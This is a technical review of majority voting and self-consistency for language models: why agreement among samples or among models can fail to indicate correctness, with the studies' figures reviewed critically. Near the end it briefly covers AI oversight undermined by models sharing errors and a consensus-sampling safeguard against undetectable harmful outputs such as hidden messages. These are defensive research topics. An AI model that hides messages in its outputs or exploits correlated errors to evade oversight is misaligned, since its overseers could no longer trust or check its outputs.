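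The data have serious limits. The students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used. Ding also found that some GPQA questions appear to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key, so a model that looks confidently wrong on them may be right. Ding repeated part of the comparison on 48 questions, this time recording the model versions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than the mini model's did (an average vote share of 89% against 82%), and both models scored 48%. This supports the finding that GPT-4.1 is more consistent without being more accurate, but the sample is too small to show that its agreement is a worse guide to correctness.

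Ding also tested three of Anthropic's Claude models on the same kind of question, sampling ten responses to each. On 88% of the 48 questions, at least 80% of responses from the largest model, Claude Opus 4.7, gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong on 36% of those questions. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of the questions where its responses strongly agreed. But Opus scored 58% overall, well below the 70% or more that Komiyama and colleagues measured for several much smaller reasoning models on the full benchmark. The 48 questions may be unusually hard, or the prompts or answer key may differ, so the result is weak evidence about Opus in general.

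Agreement can look trustworthy because the model is usually right. Bahuguna describes a 2026 study in which Zhang and colleagues tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, which the models got right about nine times in ten. They measured consistency across rewordings of each question instead of repeated samples, and 60% of the errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8. Even if every right answer had scored that high, such a score would have multiplied the odds of being right by only 1/0.6, or about 1.7. That would raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 15 to 1, and the chance of being right from 90% to about 94%.

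Agreement is more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stopped as soon as the responses reached a consensus used an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50 and made just as many errors.

### Scattered and concentrated errors

Agreement is strong evidence when a model's wrong answers differ from one another, because they then rarely agree. Suppose each sample has a probability c of being right, and two wrong samples have a probability κ (the Greek letter kappa) of giving the same wrong answer. If two samples agree, the chance that they are right is

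c² / (c² + (1 − c)²κ),

because both are right with probability c², and both give the same wrong answer with probability (1 − c)²κ. (The formula follows from the independence of the samples.) At c = 0.5, agreement between two samples means a 91% chance of being right if κ is 0.1, but only 56% if κ is 0.8.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, estimated this probability with what the preprint calls the collision index. For a question with n wrong samples, of which n_a give the wrong answer a, the index is

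C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

This index is the fraction of pairs of wrong samples that have the same answer. In the pencil example, the four wrong answers were 18, 18, 10 and 15. Only one of the six pairs matches, so the index is 1/6. If all four had been 18, it would have been 1.

Althoubi tested how reasoning changes this index using Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can write a long chain of reasoning before they answer or skip it, with the same weights. Comparing a reasoning model with a separate ordinary one would not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually differ in training data and size as well. Althoubi ran the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions both ways, with eight samples per question on five benchmarks. AMC is another school mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many subjects with up to ten options. The table's last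 column gives the percentage of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right.

| Benchmark | Model size | Collision index, reasoning off → on | Mostly wrong questions, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.38 → 0.51 | 11.4 → 3.4 |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11.8 → 3.0 |
| AIME | 8B | 0.14 → 0.26 | 79.8 → 17.0 |
| AIME | 32B | 0.10 → 0.19 | 78.7 → 13.9 |
| AMC | 8B | 0.22 → 0.25 | 30.5 → 6.0 |
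| AMC | 32B | 0.16 → 0.59 | 31.4 → 4.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.65 → 0.77 | 47.0 → 33.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.61 → 0.74 | 38.8 → 27.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.60 → 0.75 | 21.4 → 15.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.59 → 0.77 | 18.6 → 11.4 |

With reasoning on, the errors were more concentrated in all ten comparisons, which makes them harder for a vote to outweigh. But the share of questions that the model mostly got wrong also fell in all ten, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%.

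These two changes affect the benefit of voting in opposite ways. Across all eight models in the study, going from one sample to eight on MATH-500 raised accuracy by 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others, but the reasoning models had much less room to improve. Althoubi divided each gain by the distance to 100% and found that voting closed about a quarter of that distance in both groups.

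Reasoning was also a better use of tokens than voting. On MATH-500, the smaller Qwen3 model scored 94.8% with a single reasoning response, which averaged about 5,300 tokens. A vote over eight responses without reasoning scored 89.4% and used about 9,600 tokens.

The main evidence that errors concentrate is that the result is consistent across comparisons. The confidence intervals for the individual comparisons are wide, and four of the ten include zero. The ten comparisons also aren't fully independent, because they use two sizes of one model family on the same questions. Another problem is selection, since the questions a model gets wrong with reasoning are a harder set than those it gets wrong without. To address this, Althoubi restricted the comparison to questions that each version got wrong at least twice. Nine comparisons still had enough questions, and errors were more concentrated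 with reasoning in all nine.

Two explanations seem plausible, though the study doesn't separate them. Reasoning gives a model a chance to fix careless slips, which tend to be scattered, while a misunderstanding of the question remains. Faulty answer keys could also contribute. If the listed answer is wrong, a better model will give the true answer more consistently, and the index will count that answer as a concentrated error.

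Althoubi suggests that concentrated errors explain why agreement failed as a guide to correctness in Bahuguna's experiments. They can't explain all of it, because Bahuguna's models did not have a reasoning mode. But they probably explain much of it, because the non-reasoning versions of Qwen3 also had a collision index above 0.6 on GPQA Diamond.

### Weighting the votes

If a model were more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, we could give confident samples more weight and sometimes overturn a wrong majority. Althoubi tested this with weights based on six kinds of signal, such as response length, the probability the model gave to its answer, and the number of hedging words like "maybe". A seventh method combined all six. Althoubi tested the seven methods with eight models on five benchmarks, for a total of 280 combinations.

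None was significantly better than the plain vote after Althoubi corrected for the number of tests. Before the correction, only five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. The weighted vote matched the plain vote 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, so weighting may have a slight advantage, but on too few questions to matter.

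A weighted vote changes few answers because overturning a clear majority takes a large difference in confidence. If six samples give one answer and two give another, each of the two needs more than three times the weight of each of the six. Near ties are easiest to overturn, and how often they occur varies by benchmark and model.

The probability of the answer is a particularly bad way to weight votes from models that write out their reasoning. Bahuguna compared the probability of the option letter Qwen2.5 7B chose with that of the next most probable letter. The typical odds were hundreds of millions to one, even in samples that disagreed with the majority. The reasoning has apparently already determined the letter by the time the model reaches it, so the variation between samples comes from the reasoning.

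These odds do carry some information about correctness when we compare answers to different questions. Across the whole benchmark, correct samples were 5.9 percentage points more likely than wrong ones to exceed a high threshold. But among samples that answer the same question, correct ones were 1.4 points less likely to exceed it, a difference well within the margin of error. A weighted vote compares samples for the same question, so it would gain nothing from this signal.

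The best sign for a weight can change with the reasoning mode. When Althoubi fitted the combined score to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, a higher answer probability raised an answer's score with reasoning off but lowered it with reasoning on. The fit included five other signals, so this doesn't show that answer probability alone would change sign, but weights tuned for one mode could hurt in the other.

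Iwase and colleagues, whose weighted vote needed fewer tokens to reach the plateau, use a signal from the reasoning itself. According to Bahuguna, they cut a chain short, have the model rewrite the rest, and check whether it reaches the same answer. Correct chains did this more often than incorrect ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. This signal compares samples within a question, which may be why it works better. It can't help when the model returns just as reliably to a wrong answer.

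Agreement was the strongest single signal in Althoubi's data. The combination of six signals was no better than agreement alone at telling right answers from wrong ones on the four benchmarks not used for fitting.

### Semantic entropy and errors in every sample

The same question arises for free-form answers, where a program must first decide which responses mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published a widely known method for this in *Nature*. It samples ten responses and puts two in the same cluster if each one implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together, for example. It then measures how spread out the clusters are with the entropy

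H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k,

where p_k is the probability of cluster k, which we can estimate from its share of the samples. If all ten responses mean the same thing, H is 0. A 9–1 split gives 0.33, and ten different meanings give 2.3, the maximum for ten samples. Vote share looks only at the largest cluster, but semantic entropy also depends on how the remaining responses split.

Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy identifies wrong answers from models that are now old, such as Llama 2. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, while entropy based on exact wording averaged 0.69.

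Farquhar and colleagues limited their claim to confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another run may well produce a different one. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model might sometimes name the right protein variant and sometimes a similar one. They say explicitly that the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training data.

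In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well four kinds of error detector find self-consistent errors. They call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, all mean the same thing. They used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of factual questions. The ranges show AUROC across the eight combinations of model and question set.

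| Method | Errors that vary between samples | Errors repeated in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Probability the model gives its own answer | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |

Semantic entropy fails to detect self-consistent errors almost by definition. If every sample means the same thing, the entropy is at or near its lowest value, so a self-consistent error can't look more suspicious than a right answer. Right answers sometimes vary between samples, which gives them higher entropy than the errors and pushes the AUROC below 0.5. The trained classifier did much better, but it needs examples labeled right or wrong.

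Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made about as many of these errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer errors that varied between samples. As models in these families grow, agreement therefore accompanies a larger share of their remaining errors. The agreed answers may still be more reliable overall, because larger models also give many more right answers. In terms of Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is correct before seeing agreement improve, while the likelihood ratio gets worse.

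### Shared mistakes in long documents

Some errors recur because of where the relevant information is in the prompt. Models tend to use the beginning and end of a long text better than the middle, or to favour documents near the start. Byerly and Khashabi (2026), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, studied how this position bias affects methods that combine several samples. They drew eight samples per question from eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on seven sets of tasks with texts thousands of words long.

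Combining the samples gave a significant improvement over greedy decoding in only three of 56 comparisons. But on every dataset except QuALITY, GPT-4o read the eight responses and chose the best, so its choices could also have caused the poor results. On QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long articles and stories, Byerly and Khashabi used an ordinary majority vote. None of the eight models improved significantly there, and Llama 3.1 8B lost several points.

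In a controlled experiment on position bias, Byerly and Khashabi gave a model 30 documents, asked which one contained the answer to a question, and examined eight sampled responses before combining them. When the right document was near the end, all eight responses missed it nearly 60% of the time. In one example, the answer was in the last document, but seven of the eight responses used the first.

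Byerly and Khashabi describe these errors as correlated and say that they break the independence that voting needs. Samples drawn from the same prompt remain independent despite position bias, but the bias can make a wrong document the most common answer. The errors may or may not agree when no sample is right, so the 60% figure shows only that no selection method could have helped, even with a verifier.

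Changing the order of the documents between samples might help more than drawing additional samples in the same order. If the model favours whichever document comes first, reordering would make its wrong answers vary while the right one stayed the same. This is untested, and it wouldn't help a model that can't find the right document in any position.

### Questions that make agreement more or less reliable

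Agreement is stronger evidence on open-ended questions because there are many possible wrong answers, so samples are less likely to agree on one. Without reasoning, Qwen3's collision index, the chance that two wrong answers match, was between 0.10 and 0.38 on the three mathematics benchmarks and about 0.6 on the two multiple-choice ones. The number of options explains only part of this difference. If a model chose evenly among the wrong options, the index would be 0.33 with four options and 0.11 with ten. It was about 0.6 even with ten options, so the model must have kept choosing particular wrong ones. Bahuguna points out that GPQA's wrong options were written to be plausible.

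Samples can agree on a multiple-choice answer because of its position rather than its content. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions and found that the majority answer had the same content in every order on 35% of questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models also chose D too rarely, whichever answer it stood for. Shuffling the options for every sample would spread a preference for a letter over different answers.

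Lucky guesses set another limit. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, with a chance g of guessing right. Its accuracy is then a = K + (1 − K)g, so K = (a − g)/(1 − g). No signal from the model's own output can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so the highest possible AUROC is

K/a + ½ · (1 − K)g/a.

Althoubi applied this to Google's Gemma 3 12B on GPQA Diamond, where agreement had an AUROC of only 0.61. The model was right on 38.6% of the answers that counted, which implies that it got about 18% right without guessing and that more than half of its right answers were guesses. Guessing therefore limited the AUROC to 0.73. Open-ended questions would have no comparable limit because a guess would almost never be right.

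Agreement is also more reliable when the likely errors are slips rather than misconceptions. A slip is a mistake in carrying out a sound plan, like writing 3 × 12 = 38 in the pencil problem. Another sample will probably make a different slip or none, so the wrong answers spread out. A misconception is a mistake in the plan, such as overlooking the gift to Maya's brother, and every sample that makes it ends at 18. Agreement is therefore better evidence on a long calculation with a clear method than on a question that is hard to interpret.

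Agreement is weakest as evidence on trick questions, because they are designed to have an attractive wrong answer. Suppose a shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. The final price is 4% lower than the original, but the tempting answer is that it is unchanged. Nearly all people who get this wrong give that answer, and a model that gets it wrong is likely to give it too.

A collection of questions can have the same effect even if nobody wrote them as tricks. Some people build hard tests by keeping only questions that a model has just answered wrongly. If we do this to the 100 invented questions above with one response each, we keep about 7 of the 70 with a dominant right answer, 9 of the 10 with a dominant wrong answer and 18 of the 20 with scattered answers. Because the model hasn't changed, eight or more of ten new samples agree as often as before on each kind of question.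 But on the questions we kept, the strongly agreed answer is right only 44% of the time (7 in 16), instead of 87.5%.

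## Votes from different models

Taking more samples from one model can't correct a wrong answer that the model gives most often, but another model may make different mistakes. Suppose three models each answer 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and each gets one vote. The accuracy of the majority vote depends on which questions each model gets wrong.

| How the errors overlap | Majority right |
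|---|---|
| No question defeats more than one model | 100% |
| The errors are independent | 78.4% |
| The models always fail on the same questions | 70% |
| Two of the three models are wrong on 45% of the questions, and nobody is wrong on the rest | 55% |

Every model scores 70% in every row, so accuracy alone doesn't tell us whether combining models will help.

### What pooling changes

If we draw equally many samples from each of M models, answer a has an average probability of

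p̄(a) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(a),

where p_m(a) is the probability that model m gives answer a. With enough samples, the pooled vote returns the mode of this average distribution, for the same reason that one model's vote returns that model's mode. The formula applies equally to one model with several prompts.

Take the pencil problem again, with two invented models that both usually get it wrong:

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Average |
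|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (right) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 18 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.275 |
| Other | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A large vote among samples from either model alone returns a wrong answer, but the pooled vote returns the correct answer, 14. If 18 were the most common answer from both models, pooling would not help. Pooling can also hurt when a weak model gives the same wrong answer so often that it outvotes a stronger model.

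If every model answers a yes-or-no question correctly less than half the time, their average is also below half, so pooling their votes doesn't make the right answer the expected winner. Mixing models can therefore help most when there are many possible wrong answers.

### Programs and people that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a vote over the outputs is supposed to correct for each team's bugs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, ran 27 independently written programs on a million test inputs. Each program was very reliable, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

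Programs developed independently can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Differences in difficulty also make the errors in one model's samples correlated across a benchmark, and they do the same for different models if those models find the same questions hard.

Suppose the three models above are each wrong 50% of the time on the same half of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest. Each model still scores 70%, but their majority vote scores 73.6% instead of 78.4%.

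*The wisdom of the inner crowd in three large natural experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) used 1.2 million guesses from competitions with prizes to compare averages within one person and across people. Averaging many guesses by one person was only slightly more accurate than averaging one guess each from two people.

A person's squared error has a fixed part B, which all their guesses share, and a random part S. Averaging many guesses by one person leaves an error of B, while averaging one guess from each of two people with unrelated errors leaves (B + S)/2. If these two errors are nearly equal, so are B and S, which means repetition can't remove about half of a single guess's squared error. The comparison with language models is loose, because averaging numbers differs from voting, and two models may have much more in common than two people.

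### How similar are the errors of different models?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong option | If wrong choices were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
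| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

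Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree often even if they have nothing else in common. The measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that the models pick the same option if each answers according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the same chance for two independent models that give the right option the same average probabilities as the models being compared and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are right 70% of the time on four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3, or 52%. If their observed agreement is 76%, the measure is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5.

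Goel and colleagues compared 130 models, pairing only models from different developers, and still found that mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. But both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, and neither establishes the cause of the trend.

Flawed questions may be one reason different models give the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 tested models got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong option on one question, and 36 did on six others. The study traced some of this agreement to flaws in the test, so not every shared error is a mistake by the models.

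### A test on questions without a verifier

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested directly whether polling makes answers more truthful when no external verifier is available. This preprint covers five open models from three families, with 4 to 235 billion parameters. The questions all had two possible answers and came from four sources:

- BoolQ, a set of factual questions (100 questions)
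- Com2Sense, which asks whether an everyday scenario makes sense (100)
- Predict-the-Future, which asks about events after the models' training data ends (100)
- Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions (the 35 with a yes-or-no answer)

They drew 25 samples per question from each model at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, and pooled the models' samples at 1.0 into a vote of 125. They compared five rules: a plain majority, the single most confident answer, votes weighted by stated confidence, votes weighted by how popular the model expected its answer to be, and the "surprisingly popular" rule described below. No rule consistently beat a single sample. This table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of one sample and of a majority of 25 from the same model.

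| Model | Humanity's Last Exam | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Predict-the-Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.3 → 28.7 | 61.1 → 61.0 | – | 52.6 → 53.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.1 → 11.7 | 74.0 → 79.9 | 62.5 → 38.9 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.7 → 8.7 | 80.1 → 80.0 | 65.0 → 41.2 | 49.3 → 45.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2 → 25.1 | 74.8 → 77.0 | 51.7 → 28.3 | 49.8 → 50.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.4 → 20.2 | 69.9 → 69.9 | 75.6 → 77.1 | 51.8 → 52.1 |

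Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that extra samples "merely reinforce shared misconceptions" when there is no verifier. Their best evidence seems to be the results on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models did far worse than the 50% a coin toss would score. They report an accuracy of 5.7%, or two out of 35 questions. This is presumably the accuracy of the pooled vote, since it is lower than any single model's.

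However, the exam's creators selected questions that models got wrong. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that contributors tested each question on several leading models, and only those the models failed went on to human review. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this screening. Phan and colleagues call the resulting low scores "partially by design". In a blog post also titled *Humanity's last exam*, the question writer cesaregardito says that three basic models and then two advanced ones all had to answer wrongly.

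Such screening makes agreement a worse guide to the right answer, and on yes-or-no questions it can also push scores far below the 50% expected from guessing. Suppose the obvious answer is right on 80 of 100 such questions, and every model gives the obvious answer 90% of the time. Each model scores 74%. If we keep only the questions that five models all get wrong, we keep about 12 of the 20 questions whose obvious answer is wrong and almost certainly none of the other 80. A sixth model scores 10% on the remaining questions, and a majority vote among many models scores close to zero.

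So we can't use these scores to estimate how often voting fails on ordinary questions. But they support the claim that different models share errors, because Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 all came out after the screening. Rejecting questions that some models answer correctly wouldn't bring other models' scores below 50% unless those models tended to make the same errors (or some answer keys were wrong).

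The other three benchmarks are also weaker evidence than they seem:

- On BoolQ, voting raised GPT-OSS-20B by almost six points without a verifier. With 100 questions, the 95% interval for the vote runs from 72% to 88%, so this may be luck, but so may the absence of a gain for other models.
- On Predict-the-Future, single samples were right about half the time. The models showed no sign of knowing anything about the outcomes, so there was little for a vote to recover.
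- On Com2Sense, voting cost three of the four models about 23 points each, and the paper doesn't explain why.

The Com2Sense figures are hard to reconcile. GPT-OSS-20B's samples were right 62.5% of the time on average. Even if they were always right on the questions where its vote was right, they would have to be right almost 39% of the time on the others to reach that average. With splits that close, about a fifth of the majorities on those other questions should change between one set of 25 samples and the next. But the most common answer changed in only 1.5% of Com2Sense cases when the temperature went from 0.7 to 1.0. The single-sample and majority scores may therefore come from different responses or different scoring.

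Across all four benchmarks, the change in temperature altered the most common answer in 2.9% of cases. Samples from a fixed prompt are independent, and we should expect a stable majority once a vote has settled on the mode. For example, a model that was always right would have a change rate of zero. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues instead take the 2.9% rate as a sign that samples aren't independent.

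They also describe yes-or-no questions as the most favourable setting for polling. Votes on these questions are the easiest to count, but all the wrong votes go to the same answer. When wrong votes are split among several answers, the right answer can win with 30% of the votes.

This difference probably explains why voting works better in mathematics. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues say voting works there because verifiers filter out wrong answers, but PaLM's gains on GSM8K and GPT-OSS-20B's on AIME 2025 came from counting answers without a verifier.

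Their own data support this. They drew 200 samples for each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, and a plain vote was right on 74.2% to 96.1% of the problems, depending on the model. The errors left after voting were highly concentrated. On 53% of the MATH questions that several models got wrong, the models converged on the same wrong answer.

### Agreement where there is no right answer

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also looked for agreement that shared knowledge couldn't explain. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, showed each to several models, and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no correct answer, but some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance would predict. The pattern was similar at temperatures 0 and 1.

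They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two models would reach by favouring the same letters overall. The highest value was about 0.35. If both models chose each letter equally often, this would mean they matched on 51% of the strings, compared with 25% by chance. Something in the individual strings must therefore have led both models towards the same letter.

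Shared facts can't explain the agreement, since random strings don't contain any. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute it to similar built-in tendencies. Shared training text could still have produced those tendencies, for instance a habit of repeating a letter that appears in the prompt. Each of the capital letters A, B, C and D appears in around three in ten of the strings. The experiment shows that models can agree for reasons unrelated to truth, but not how much of their agreement on real questions arises this way.

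### The surprisingly popular answer

A majority vote can pick the wrong answer even when some voters know the right one. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence didn't help, because those who said yes and those who said no were about equally confident.

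The "surprisingly popular" rule asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will vote, then selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. For example, suppose 80% of voters wrongly say yes and expect 95% to agree, while 20% say no and expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80%, or 92%, which leaves 8% for no. Since 20% say no, "no" wins.

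Prelec and colleagues prove that no rule using only votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even with ideal voters. Their proof constructs two questions on which both of these are identical:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia, South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes if yes is true | 95% | 67% |
| Share voting yes if no is true | 67% | 17% |
| Actual share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
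| Confidence of yes voters / no voters | 67% / 83% | 67% / 83% |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

The voters know the first two rows but not which case is real, so their predictions lie in between. A 67% yes vote is lower than predicted for Philadelphia and higher than predicted for Columbia.

In tests with 490 questions on capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. The rule needs a minority who know the right answer and expect others to get it wrong, so it can't help if nobody has the relevant evidence.

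Samples from a single model are unlikely to include such a minority, because they all come from the same weights. Different models could in principle supply one, so Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked each model what percentage of language models would say yes. The models predicted the vote much better than they judged their own correctness, but the rule gave no consistent improvement. On Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time, so the rule was right about 20% of the time. That is better than the pooled majority's apparent 5.7% but much worse than a coin toss, which may be why the paper's main text describes the rule's signal as pointing away from the truth while the appendix reports large gains from it.

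Naman Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, adapted the idea to one model without asking for predictions. He scored each candidate response r to a question q by

P(r | q) / P(r | "?"),

the probability of the response after the question divided by its probability after a bare question mark. Asked which Dutch city has the government's headquarters, a model might favour Amsterdam because the name is common everywhere. Dividing by the baseline favours The Hague, whose probability depends more on the question.

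The score improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by up to 24 points with the old models GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. The benchmark's questions invite popular misconceptions, which favours a method that penalizes popular answers. The gains did not extend to every category of question.

### When every model is wrong

A vote can't return the right answer if none of the models gives it. Josef Chen measures how often this happens in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a single-author company preprint. If β is the fraction of questions that every model gets wrong, any method that returns one of the models' answers has an accuracy of at most 1 − β. Chen tested up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

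| Questions | Models | Best single model | At least one right | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 17 of 330 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 5 of 63 |
| GPQA Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 100% | 0 of 130 |

Chen then removed the options from 79 GPQA questions and asked for free-form answers. For ten of the questions (12.7%), every model now gave a wrong answer. When options are given, a few lucky guesses among dozens of models are enough to make it look as though each question can be solved by at least one model.

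The MATH-500 figure probably overstates how often all models fail. In Althoubi's experiments, a single response from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 94.8% on the full benchmark, as high as Chen's supposed limit for 67 models combined. The 330 questions may be harder than the rest, but strict grading or faulty answer keys could also make every model look wrong on the same question. A panel of five language models graded the free-form answers to GPQA questions, which could add errors.

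Chen also shows that the correlation between pairs of models can't determine β. In a small example, three models are each wrong on half of a set of yes-or-no questions, and any two of them are uncorrelated.

| Pattern of errors | All three wrong | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 12.5% | 50% |
| Zero or two models wrong on every question | 0% | 25% |
| One or three models wrong on every question | 25% | 75% |

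In the last two rows, the four possible patterns are equally likely. The correlations are the same in every row, but the vote's accuracy ranges from 25% to 75%. The last row has the most accurate vote even though it also has the most questions that no model gets right, so a low limit doesn't imply a bad vote. Finding out whether a particular group of models votes well requires testing the whole group on questions with known answers.

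Unequal accuracy among models can hurt a majority vote as much as shared errors do. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from 15 models. On average, the majority vote scored 10 points lower than the group's best member on a hard benchmark and two points lower on an easier mix, because two weak models could outvote a strong one.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar loss. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model, and models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The paper attributes the loss to shared errors, but differences in accuracy may have contributed. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, which the paper takes as evidence that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence on a multiple-choice test, because the figure includes lucky guesses.

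### Mixtures that do help

Mixing models works better when they are about equally accurate. Chen compared three samples from the best model with one sample from each of three models, chosen from a pool of six that scored between 74% and 86.5%. The correlation between errors was 0.80 within the single model and 0.42 across models. The mixed group scored 2.7 points higher on average and was ahead in all 60 splits of the data. On MATH-500 its advantage was two points, which was not statistically significant.

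We can also use labelled examples to learn which voters to trust. In a small single-author study, *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) used about 3,200 questions with known answers to train a separate model to choose among the answers of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its inputs included how similar the answers were, which model wrote each one, and a quality score for the reasoning, so it is a trained verifier that uses agreement as one input. On 800 test questions, it scored 4.6 points above the best single model, while a majority vote scored 3.5 points below that model.

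Komiyama and colleagues fit one weight per model on questions with known answers, and report weighted mixtures that beat every model in them. Such weights can stop weak models from outvoting strong ones, but they are the same for every question, so they can't be used to tell which model is right on a particular one. Chen tested four methods that try to predict this from the question alone, and they gained almost nothing over always using the best model. One of them, a language model given a description of every candidate's strengths, chose the same model for every question.

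Changing the prompt is an easier way to get different votes from one model. It can change the model's most common answer much more than changing the temperature does. In Ding's experiment, reordering the options often changed GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer, but Yu and colleagues' eight prompt structures barely changed the vote's accuracy. A new prompt can remove errors that depend on wording or order, but it can't add knowledge that the model lacks.

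### Answering only when the models agree

A system can decline to answer when the votes are split. If the three models with 70% accuracy make independent errors on yes-or-no questions, they are unanimous 37% of the time, and the unanimous answer is right 92.7% of the time. If their errors always coincide, they are always unanimous and right 70% of the time. How well abstaining works therefore depends on how well disagreement predicts error.

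A system can also pass the questions it declines to a stronger model. Chen sampled five answers from GPT-5 nano, a small model that scored 74.8% by vote, and sent questions with low agreement to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 92.1%. On held-out questions, this was 11.4 points more accurate than randomly splitting the questions between the two models at the same cost. Ranking answers by agreement put a right answer above a wrong one 90% of the time.

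*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies abstention to safety. It addresses harmful outputs that nobody could recognize by inspecting them, such as text with a hidden message. The method uses k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. In outline, it works like this:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and sample a response y.
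2. Compute the probability that each model gives to y. Let L(y) be the average of the s lowest, and p̄(y) the average of all k.
3. Return y with probability L(y)/p̄(y). Otherwise, try again.
4. Abstain after a fixed number of failed attempts.

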